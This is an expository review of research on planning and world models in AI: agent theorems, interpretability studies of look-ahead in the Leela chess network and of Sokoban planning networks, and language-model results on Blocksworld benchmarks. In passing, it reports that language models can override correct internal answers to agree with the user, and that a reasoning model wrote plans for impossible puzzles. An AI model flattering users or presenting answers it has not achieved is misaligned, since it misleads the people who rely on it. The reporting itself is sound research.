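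The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same to it, the agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if taking longer counted against the agent.

Simpler bets are also enough. Cifuentes lets the agent bet on either a run of successes or a run of failures. If the ferry sails with probability 0.7, three sailings in a row (34%) are more likely than one cancellation (30%), but four in a row (24%) are less likely. An optimal agent's choices in just these two bets show that the true probability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

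The wandering agent is the part of this work most relevant to planning. It can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by answering one question about probability and then moving at random. So although the theorem is stated in terms of depth and sub-goals, it doesn't require an agent to be skilled at carrying out long sequences of steps.

### A lookup table would pass

The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, so it also applies to a competent lookup table. Such a table would have an entry for each bet on the ferry, with "right" for every *k* up to 6 and "left" from 7 onwards. The number 0.7 wouldn't be in the table, but anyone could estimate it from where the entries change. In this sense the table contains a world model, although a program that used it would never predict anything about the ferry.

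The table needn't be large. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and an outcome. Bets on 25 attempts at each combination would need 50,000 one-bit entries. Another 400 entries could give directions from every state to every other. A program that looked up its first move, followed the directions and tried the required action each time it arrived would do as well as possible on all these bets. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a network with about 14,000 parameters could store the table and the directions.

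Someone would have to fill in the table, and the easiest way would be to use the true probabilities. The prediction would then have happened beforehand, as with the chess tablebase.

*robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, an essay inspired by the theorem, points out that in every finite environment some finite lookup table performs as well as anyone likes, which is a problem for any argument from performance alone. Richens and colleagues' procedure takes a policy as its only input, so it returns the same world model for a planner and for a table that makes the same choices.

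Richens and colleagues write that the theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". It shows only that the agent's choices carry enough information to reconstruct the environment. The paper's title is easier to misread, because both "contain" and "need", the word used in the conference version (*General agents need world models*), suggest a component that the agent consults.

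A related result shows that "information about the world" can mean very little. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent whose only aim is to collect as much reward as possible from states that differ in value. They show that an observer with no prior knowledge of the environment would learn exactly *n* log *m* bits about it from being told the optimal policy, where *n* is the number of states (not the depth) and *m* is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits.

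A list that gives one of five actions for each of twenty states takes exactly as many bits to write down as the information about the environment, so the list alone could contain all of that information. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form a world model takes inside an agent.

The 2025 theorem is still a great improvement on the good regulator theorem, an older result with a similar slogan. In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the 1970 theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed response as the model. A device that did the same thing in every state would qualify, even though nobody could learn about the environment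 from it. The newer theorem recovers actual probabilities, which anyone could use to make predictions.

### Adding the argument from compression

The 50,000-entry table passes only because the proof uses so few goals. If the bets could involve any number of attempts up to a billion, the table would need an entry for every combination of *k* and the number of attempts, which is more than any real memory could hold. If a system of limited size did well on a large random sample of such bets, we could conclude from the compression argument that it was using some general procedure.

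Together, the two arguments support the conclusion that such a system must use the same stored information to answer many different requests, and that this information and the system's procedure must be enough to work out approximately how the environment responds to its actions.

It doesn't follow that the system represents what would happen if it chose one option or the other. Suppose one program stores 0.7 as the ferry's chance of sailing. For each bet, it calculates the probability of both results and picks the more likely one. Another program stores 0.7 as a threshold. It divides *k* by the number of attempts, turns right if the answer is below 0.7 and turns left otherwise, without calculating what the ferry will do. The two programs make almost exactly the same choices and need very little storage, but only the first compares the consequences of its options.

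A rule can succeed because of facts it never represents. The rule about last open days succeeds this way, because of facts about the future. So although the threshold works only because it matches the ferry's record, that doesn't show that the threshold is a prediction under another name. To find out which program is running, someone has to look inside it and check whether it computes the two probabilities and whether changing them changes its first move.

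Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, treats this missing step as an open research problem. He quotes Scott Garrabrant's question, "does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?", and asks under which conditions the answer would be yes. The theorem proves that certain behaviour requires certain information, which is a much weaker claim than that it requires a certain architecture.

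### How far a language model fits

Language models don't fit the theorem's assumptions well. If the model's state is the text so far, the model can read it in full but can never return to an earlier state, because text only gets longer. The proof depends on returning to the harbour repeatedly. If the state is instead the world that the text describes, the model has access to only a small part of it, and its goals also come as descriptions. Cifuentes's extension covers hidden states only if success depends on the real states.

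An agent may also do well on some transitions and badly on others. Lu and colleagues prove that if goals can be of any depth, a suboptimal agent without memory can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 on all of them. They therefore test one transition at a time and draw conclusions only about the transitions on which the agent does well. In one experiment, they put a key and a door at places in a maze where the agent had passed their test, and it reached both by nearly optimal routes. When they put a pen and some paper at places where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops. A language model's world model might be similarly patchy, but their test is hard to apply outside a simulator because it requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them.

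The goals are also unlike ordinary requests. Harwood and colleagues call them unnatural, and travellers don't ask for a trip on which the ferry sails more than 17 times in 25 attempts. A model that succeeds at ordinary itineraries might also do well on such goals, but we would have to test it to find out.

A further difficulty is that the traveller's request states the relevant facts. Someone who varied her request and worked out the opening days from the model's itineraries would only recover what she had typed. This would show that the model had used the facts in her message, but the rule about last open days uses them too.

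The training text of language models gives a more direct reason to expect them to have information about the consequences of actions. As Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, this text is full of descriptions of actions and their results. Predicting the next word sometimes means predicting what a person will do, and sometimes what will happen as a result. A model trained on enough travellers' stories could learn that people who turn up during a ferry strike don't get to the island. The theorem cannot establish whether the model uses that information when it writes "museum" under Friday.

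## Game-playing networks that choose moves without running a search

To find out whether a network uses what it has learned about consequences, researchers have to examine it while it chooses. They have made the most progress with networks that play games, because the rules are fixed and researchers can use a strong program to identify which later moves a network should be representing if it looks ahead.

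### Fifteen billion evaluations

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on scores from the Stockfish engine shows how much amortized planning can achieve. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, about 24 years of computing in total. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of a player's chance of winning after a given move. The largest network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It receives a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances between 0% and 100%. A small program runs the network on each legal move, usually about thirty, and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

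That program compares the moves by their scores, much as the program that reads a tablebase does, and this step is trivial. Each score depends on everything both players might do afterwards, and the network produces it in one forward pass, a single run through its layers.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned from games played by earlier versions of themselves. The tournament ratings aren't directly comparable with those on Lichess.

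| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| The 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |

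Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network did worse against programs than against humans. Humans resign hopeless games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. Most humans on the site rarely play programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be on the same scale. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more than humans do.

The network has trouble finishing games because it has no memory of its earlier moves. If one move forces checkmate in three and another in five, both fall into the top range of scores, so the network can alternate between two winning plans until it draws or even loses. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish, a search program, choose when the five best moves all scored above 99%, so the network had some help from search in games it had nearly won. The network evaluates each position from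 scratch, even during a long attack that an opponent might take for a plan.

A network doesn't need to be very large to play this way. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched the strength of the networks above with a thirtieth of the computation by improving how the network represents the positions of the squares.

### What the overlap figures rule out

Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorisation because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The training data contained 14.7% of the ordinary test positions but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions. Even if the network recalled the answers for all the overlapping puzzle positions, it solved about 94% of the puzzles some other way.

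The network's limited storage capacity supports this conclusion. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 270 million parameters can hold about a billion bits. At seven bits each, the 15.3 billion scores need 107 billion bits, so a table of them would have to be compressed more than a hundredfold to fit in the network.

This evidence rules out a lookup table, but it doesn't show whether the network uses heuristics or look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method, but their results show only that it can approximate Stockfish's scores. It could do that without searching, just as an experienced hiker can glance at a map and estimate how long a route will take without tracing the whole path.

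They also looked for one sign of an internal search. If each layer could carry a line of play a little further, networks with more layers should do better, even with the same number of parameters. In a smaller set of experiments, accuracy on puzzles was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. Depth clearly helps up to a point, but elaborate heuristics also need several layers, so this isn't clear evidence of search. Search also doesn't explain why two layers did better than four.

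Unfamiliar positions are a harder test. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's preferred moves. They first removed from the training data every position in which a side had more pieces of some kind than it starts with, such as three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour, which can happen when pawns are promoted. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles of the kind they had removed, close to its 58.8% on ordinary ones. They also made up positions with two to four white rooks and as many as fifteen white knights. In these, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice.

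The network had evidently learned how pieces move in a way that carries over to strange boards, but its ability to choose good moves carried over less well. We would expect this if it relied on heuristics tuned to ordinary games. It could still be looking ahead, because a network could correctly work out where the pieces would go and then misjudge the resulting position.

### Looking for later moves inside Leela

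Jenner and colleagues removed the search program that Leela normally uses and studied the inside of its move-choosing network. The network is another case of amortized planning, since its developers trained it on the results of searches guided by an earlier network. It has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it handles each of the board's 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles each token. It tends to store information about a move at the squares the move involves, so researchers know which squares to examine.

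A strong player doesn't need to calculate in every position, and presumably a network doesn't either. Jenner and colleagues therefore selected positions in which simple heuristics would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have only one winning first move and removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also removed those that Leela got wrong, because there would be no reason to expect the right continuation inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves.

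Their first line of evidence comes from activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which Leela preferred a different move, although the weaker network's choice hardly changed. They then copied Leela's activity from the altered board into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In the middle layers, patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the altered square, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. So interfering with the network's information about h4, where nothing happens until two moves later, can change its choice of first move.

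The second line of evidence concerns attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the one number controlling this connection to zero and left about 1.5 million similar numbers unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the odds by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's 4,095 other connections to zero had a much smaller effect.

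Other heads follow how a particular type of piece moves. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then blocked the heads for the piece that would make the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the odds of the correct move again fell by at least as much as they would if its probability dropped from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network was apparently using information about what a piece could do from a square it hadn't reached yet.

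Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move from the network's internal activity, given where the first move lands. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. This result is strong evidence that Leela uses a later move to choose the present one, when combined with the interventions, which had far smaller effects when applied to other squares and heads.

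The evidence for look-ahead covers only the selected puzzles and is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that moved there. That was true of only 47% before selection, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each position, so they had evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

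### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested how much further ahead the same network looks. Probes found the fifth move less reliably than the third, and the seventh only poorly, though still better than in a random network. The seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, seems to be close to the network's limit. In some puzzles, the head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth, depending on the pattern of squares where the pieces land. The same patterns matter later in the line as well as at the start. Another head does something similar, mainly in lines that don't end in checkmate.

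Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines of play, as search requires, using 609 puzzles in which it gave roughly equal probability to two good first moves. Each first move led to a different third move. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This suggests that the two lines compete, and that their later moves affect which one the network chooses.

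A newer Leela network also seems to process rival moves largely separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activity into thousands of simpler features, such as "a rook defends this square". The sets of one hundred features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average. In positions where the network rated one move much higher than the other, removing a feature changed later features behind the same move by an average of 67%, but those behind the rival move by only about 2%.

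In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, White's queen can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7, which Black's rook doesn't defend. When they copied the feature for a defending rook onto h7, the probability of the queen's move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as it should if the network takes account of a possible recapture. But even before this change, the network gave a different move a higher probability, 35.8%. The cause was a white pawn on g2 that had nothing to do with the checkmate. When they removed that pawn from the board, the probability of the queen's move rose to 91.7%.

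### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Leela makes such mistakes quite often. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) describes thousands of puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers and then answers wrongly.

A method called the logit lens applies the network's final output stage to the activity after an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. The choices after the first layers are at a beginner's level, and they get stronger layer by layer. In one puzzle, queen moves rank highest at first, then captures, then checks, and the winning knight sacrifice ranks highest only at the end.

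In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the last one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, and compared them with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to play the rest of the winning line correctly once the first move had been made for it. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in most cases the network played a quiet move instead.

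A lucky heuristic could explain some of this. If a middle layer favours checks, it will get the right answer to every puzzle that begins with one, without looking ahead. So the researchers repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and cutting the connection back to the first move's square again lowered the probability of the right answer. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore present in the forgotten puzzles too, and it contributed to a move that the network didn't play.

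Later layers seem to override it in favour of safer moves. Using Stockfish's formulas for factors such as king safety, Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's last layers shift towards cautious moves. They then adjusted activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Some of that success may come from making the network play more boldly on puzzles that reward bold play. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before and 62.4% of the forgotten ones. We would expect the higher rate for forgotten puzzles if their solutions were already available, but those puzzles may also have been easier. With the change, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had been getting wrong and failed 129 that it had been getting right.

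When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the network's training targets on these positions, an average of 93.1% of the search went to the correct move. If the positions had come up in training, the network would have been rewarded for the solution, so the fault doesn't lie in what it was trained to do. Caution presumably helps in most games, and the network carries it over to the rare positions where caution loses.

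These results make it harder to infer from an answer how a system produced it. A tablebase gives perfect answers without any look-ahead during play, while Leela can look ahead and still give a wrong answer. If a language model sent the traveller to the castle on Friday, we couldn't conclude that it had failed to work out the clash on Saturday. It might have represented the clash and still favoured the castle because it is next to her hotel.

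Inferring a network's output from its internal process is no safer. Someone who had found Leela's look-ahead and shown that it affects the choice of move would have wrongly predicted that Leela would solve every forgotten puzzle. To predict a network's behaviour from a mechanism inside it, we also need to know what else influences the output and how strongly.

### Networks that push boxes

The clearest evidence of planning in a network comes from a simpler game, Sokoban, in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which moves that lead to reward become more likely. Its designers gave it no planner and no explicit model of what moves do, but it has a helpful structure, with a place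 for each square of the grid and three rounds of computation before every move.

For each square, the researchers trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form routes from each box to a target. As the network computes, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and when a short route turns out to be blocked, a longer one replaces it. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the extra computation made the predictions more accurate.

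Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans. In levels designed with a short and a long route, they added activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the first step down the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long route and still solved the level 98.8% of the time, and pushed a box the long way round 80.6% of the time. With activity from random probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The network therefore forms plans and acts on them. The remaining condition is that it evaluates plans by their consequences. For this, Bush and colleagues relied mostly on examples of plans changing.

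In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the mechanism behind those changes in a closely related network. The network keeps several maps of the grid for each direction of movement, some for moves that are due soon and some for later ones. High activity on a square means that a box there will move in that map's direction. The network's parameters extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Because these parameters encode where a push in each direction would take a box, they amount to part of a world model.

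Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. If a route runs into an obstacle, the negative activity spreads back along the route and erases its last steps, which allows another route to form. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. When they cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

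They also tested whether the maps matter for solving levels. Erasing what 59 of these maps had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6% drop in the network's success rate, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 maps. Erasing just 37 route maps, the same number as in the other group, still caused a 41.3% drop. They found the same kinds of machinery in four other networks they had trained independently.

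The network plans in the full sense, because it represents where each push would lead, drops routes that fail and moves the player accordingly. It tends to take the shorter of two routes because the shorter one usually connects the box to its target first. It doesn't score complete routes and pick the best.

### Recognised patterns or worked-out moves?

An objection to the chess results appears in *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, an online discussion of Jenner and colleagues' work. Leela usually solves these puzzles, so it must contain the information needed to solve them. Finding that information doesn't show how it got there. The network might have trained on so many similar positions that a certain arrangement of knight, pawn and rook triggers the entire sequence at once: knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4. A probe would then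 find the third move, and altering its representation could make the network get the first move wrong, even though the network never computed what the rook could do from h4.

Even a network that recalled a stored sequence of moves would use its representation of a future move to choose the present one, which is all that look-ahead requires. The objection is about whether the network derives the sequence from the way the pieces move and whether it compares the sequence with others. This matters because a stored sequence helps only in positions that resemble those seen in training.

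The evidence from Leela favours derivation but doesn't settle the question. Its heads for knights, bishops and rooks follow the rules of movement from any square, and the same head can handle the third move or the fifth. But a large set of short patterns, each covering a move or two, might look much the same from outside when joined end to end. At some point, joining patterns in new ways to see where they lead is the same as working out a line of play. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The fact that Leela processes alternative moves separately doesn't settle the question either, because pattern detectors that each favoured a different move would also be largely separate.

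The objector proposes removing every example of a particular tactic from the training data to see whether the network still finds it, and expects that it wouldn't. If it did, and if patching showed that it used the later moves to do so, a stored sequence would be an unlikely explanation. Mészáros and colleagues removed unusual combinations of pieces, but a familiar tactic works much the same with a third queen on the board, so their result doesn't show whether a network can find a tactic that was missing from its training data.

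Another useful experiment would change what a move leads to in the network's representation. Researchers could alter the network's activity so that the square next to Black's king counts as an escape route after the rook reaches h4. A network that works through consequences should then no longer favor the knight sacrifice two moves earlier, and should choose whichever other move is now best. Lin and colleagues' experiment with a false rook on h7 was of this kind, but it concerned only an immediate reply.

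The Sokoban networks meet this standard fairly well. Their routes grow step by step through parameters that work the same way on every part of the grid, so they don't need stored routes. Bush and colleagues show them revising plans when walls appear or disappear mid-level, which never happened in training. Taufeeque and colleagues got their network, trained only on levels of 10 by 10 squares, to solve one of 40 by 40. To do this, they made the parameters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which kept longer routes from fading. It is hard to see how this could have worked if the network were recognising whole routes.

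### From boards to text

Developers trained Leela's network to match the results of past searches, and it learned to use future moves in a single forward pass. So we can't conclude that a text predictor doesn't look ahead just because it was trained to predict other people's choices or because it produces one token at a time. Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that we can't immediately draw conclusions about language models from it.

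Sandmann and colleagues' warning applies more directly to text predictors. They cite studies of language models in which a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but later layers replace it, either because the prompt contained wrong examples or because the model tends to agree with the user. The final answers of these models can therefore fail to show what they have computed, and this conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that the models plan.

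Language models can also play chess from the written record of a game. Ruoss and colleagues tested one of OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which solved 66.5% of the puzzles and reached a rating of 1755 against other programs. Those scores leave open the same question as the transformer's scores. The interventions on Leela can't settle it, because they were done on a different network with different training.

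Look-ahead is probably harder to learn from text than from chess, for several reasons. Leela receives the whole board at once, and information can pass between any two squares in either direction. A text predictor has to assemble the situation from a description, and information in it flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Leela also learns a single game with fixed rules, whereas a language model is trained on thousands of kinds of task, most of them too rare for training to favor specialized machinery. Finally, Leela's training targets came from searches that had tried alternative moves, while published itineraries seldom include the alternatives their authors rejected.

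The Sokoban networks have a further advantage over transformers because they run the same layers several times before each move and keep their activity from one move to the next. A transformer runs each token through a fixed number of layers. It can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, but then the planning is no longer entirely latent.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the findings in chess and Sokoban as specific to their tasks and limited to a fixed horizon. The planning Hanna and Ameisen found in language models wasn't general either, because the models didn't use the same circuit for every task. A network could therefore look ahead in one kind of problem and rely on heuristics in another.

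The methods carry over to text predictors better than the results do. Jenner and colleagues could look for the third move in the network because a chess engine had already identified it. The answer to the traveller's first request is also known in advance, since only one order works and "castle" has to come last. Most requests have many good plans, so researchers would first have to find out which of them, if any, the model was about to write.

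## Block-stacking puzzles and problems nobody had solved

To test plans written as text, researchers need problems that anyone can state in ordinary sentences and that a computer can mark even when many answers are correct. They usually use Blocksworld. Slaney and Thiébaux write in *Blocks World* that no other example has appeared as often in AI planning research since the 1960s, although it has little practical use.

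The puzzle has a table and some labelled blocks, which stand alone or in stacks. A move takes one block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another block with nothing on top. The table has room for every block. The solver receives a starting arrangement and a goal and must list moves that lead from one to the other.

Suppose block C is on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a single stack with A on B and B on C. The plan that works is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Finishing one half of the goal before working on the other fails in either order. If the solver starts by putting B on C, A is at the bottom of the stack, and B has to come off again to free it. If the solver starts by moving C to the table and putting A on B, B can't go onto C until A comes off.

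### Counting the arrangements

To count the arrangements of *n* blocks in *k* stacks, write the blocks in a row, which gives *n*! possible orders, and cut the row into *k* pieces at some of its *n* − 1 gaps. Each piece is a stack. It doesn't matter where the stacks stand on the table, so divide by *k*!. Adding up the results for every *k* from 1 to *n* gives

number of arrangements = Σ C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *n*! ÷ *k*!

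where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For three blocks, this is 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. A puzzle consists of a start and a goal, so the number of puzzles is the square of the number of arrangements.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Pairs of start and goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 169 |
| 5 | 501 | 251,001 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 3.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 20 | 3.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>41</sup> |

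A table of plans for five blocks would fit in a small network. A table for ten blocks would be far too large even for a model with a trillion parameters, unless it ignored the labels on the blocks, as the sorted table of week-long trips ignored the names of the places. Ignoring the labels would leave only about a billion puzzles with ten blocks, but more than 10<sup>22</sup> with twenty. By the argument from compression, a system that solved a large random sample of the twenty-block puzzles couldn't be looking up finished plans.

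### Take everything down, then build

It needn't be looking ahead either, because a simple rule solves every puzzle. The rule is to move blocks to the table one at a time until no block stands on another, then build each goal stack from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, once down and once up, so *n* blocks take at most 2*n* moves. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) describes the same procedure and notes that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of blocks.

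Someone who follows the rule never has to consider what a move will lead to. The goal describes a future state, but it is given in the puzzle, as the opening days were given in the traveller's request. A program wouldn't need to keep track of the blocks. It could go through each starting stack from top to bottom, then each goal stack from bottom to top, and print a move for each block. On the three-block puzzle, the rule produces the same three moves as careful thought.

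The rule can waste moves on other puzzles. Suppose there are two stacks, A, B, C and D, E, F, each listed from top to bottom. The goal is three stacks of two, with A on F, E on B and D on C. The rule takes seven moves. A solver who first puts D and E on the table can then move A straight onto F and finish in six. The shortest plan takes five moves: A to the table, B to the table, D onto C, E onto B, A onto F. At the start, A and D seem to be in the same position, since each is on top of one stack and has to go onto the bottom block of the other. Setting A aside is better because it helps free the places that both D and E need.

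Gupta and Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. A method that always found it quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) states that the simple rule never takes more than twice the minimum number of steps. That limit holds only if the solver leaves alone any block already in its final place. Otherwise, the rule would take down a finished stack and rebuild it.

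Without look-ahead, finding the shortest plan is therefore harder than finding a correct plan of any length, though a more elaborate rule might often find the shortest one.

### The same puzzle in disguise

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that presents Blocksworld and similar problems to language models. The prompt explains in words how to pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks. Lifting a block and placing it count as separate steps, so the three-move plan above has six steps. Some tasks ask for the quickest plan, but the group tracked progress with a set of 600 puzzles that accepts any correct plan. These puzzles have three to five blocks, few enough for a lookup table to cover.

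In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". A language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, rather than returning exactly what was stored as a database does, so its output can draw on stored text without matching any of it. On this view, GPT-4 might have done better than earlier models only because it had more text to draw on, not because it searched for plans.

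To test this, the group made retrieval harder by replacing the usual names for the actions and relations with unrelated words. In this version, called Mystery Blocksworld, unstacking a block might become "feasting", and being on top of something might become "craving" it. The prompt still includes what each action requires and changes, so a conventional planning program would work just as well. But the puzzle no longer resembles anything people have written about stacking blocks.

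*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) collects scores up to September 2024 for prompts without a solved example.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Among the first three, the disguise eliminated almost all success. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 the key for translating the new words back into the old ones, it solved only 10%. Language models are good at translating, so a model with a reliable general method for Blocksworld should have gained much more from the key.

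It is less clear that the models were retrieving plans. A heuristic learned from texts about blocks might also depend on the wording. A network could even look ahead by using what it has learned about real blocks, and lose that ability when the prompt no longer mentions any. Success on the disguised version wouldn't prove look-ahead either, since unstacking all the blocks and rebuilding works whatever the actions are called. The test shows how much a system depends on familiar wording, but not how it produces a plan.

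### Reasoning models

The last model in the table, OpenAI's o1-preview, was an early reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their working at length before answering, and their training includes reinforcement learning that rewards working that leads to correct answers.

In 2024, its score fell to 37% when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings. On 110 ordinary puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks, all needing at least 20 steps, it solved only 24%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. A system that reliably followed the simple rule would have solved them all.

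They also tested it on puzzles with no solution. Because the rule leads from any arrangement to any other, a Blocksworld puzzle is unsolvable only if its goal contradicts itself, such as A on B, B on C and C on A. The researchers made 100 of these by adding a contradictory requirement to the goal. The model recognised 27 as impossible, gave an empty answer to 19 and wrote full plans for the other 54. In the version with random strings, it recognised 16% and called 11.5% of the solvable puzzles impossible. A system can notice the contradiction by checking the goal, without looking ahead, so these failures aren't direct evidence about planning. They are consistent with a system that produces something resembling a typical plan even when no plan exists.

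Newer models do much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged about 97% on four sets of problems from PlanBench, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than in a system that translated the problems into a formal planning language.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report the hardest tests in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, and their Blocksworld puzzles had up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked every plan. For the disguised version, they replaced all the names with random strings. They gave conventional planners half an hour per problem. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner on Blocksworld, had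 won a track of the 2023 planning competition.

| Solver | Blocksworld, out of 45 | Disguised, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 |

Across all eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 ordinary problems and 231 of the disguised ones, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu. It can't have had a stored plan for each of these problems, and it hardly relied on familiar words.

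The model's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld, so it could still have drawn on what it had read about them. But it never recognised the other four. The disguise led it to solve seven fewer problems in each group, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

Some models still depend heavily on the wording. As Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more of the terms in fairly small Blocksworld puzzles in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, the share of valid plans from the model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model still answered every puzzle, but it made more illegal moves and more errors of form.

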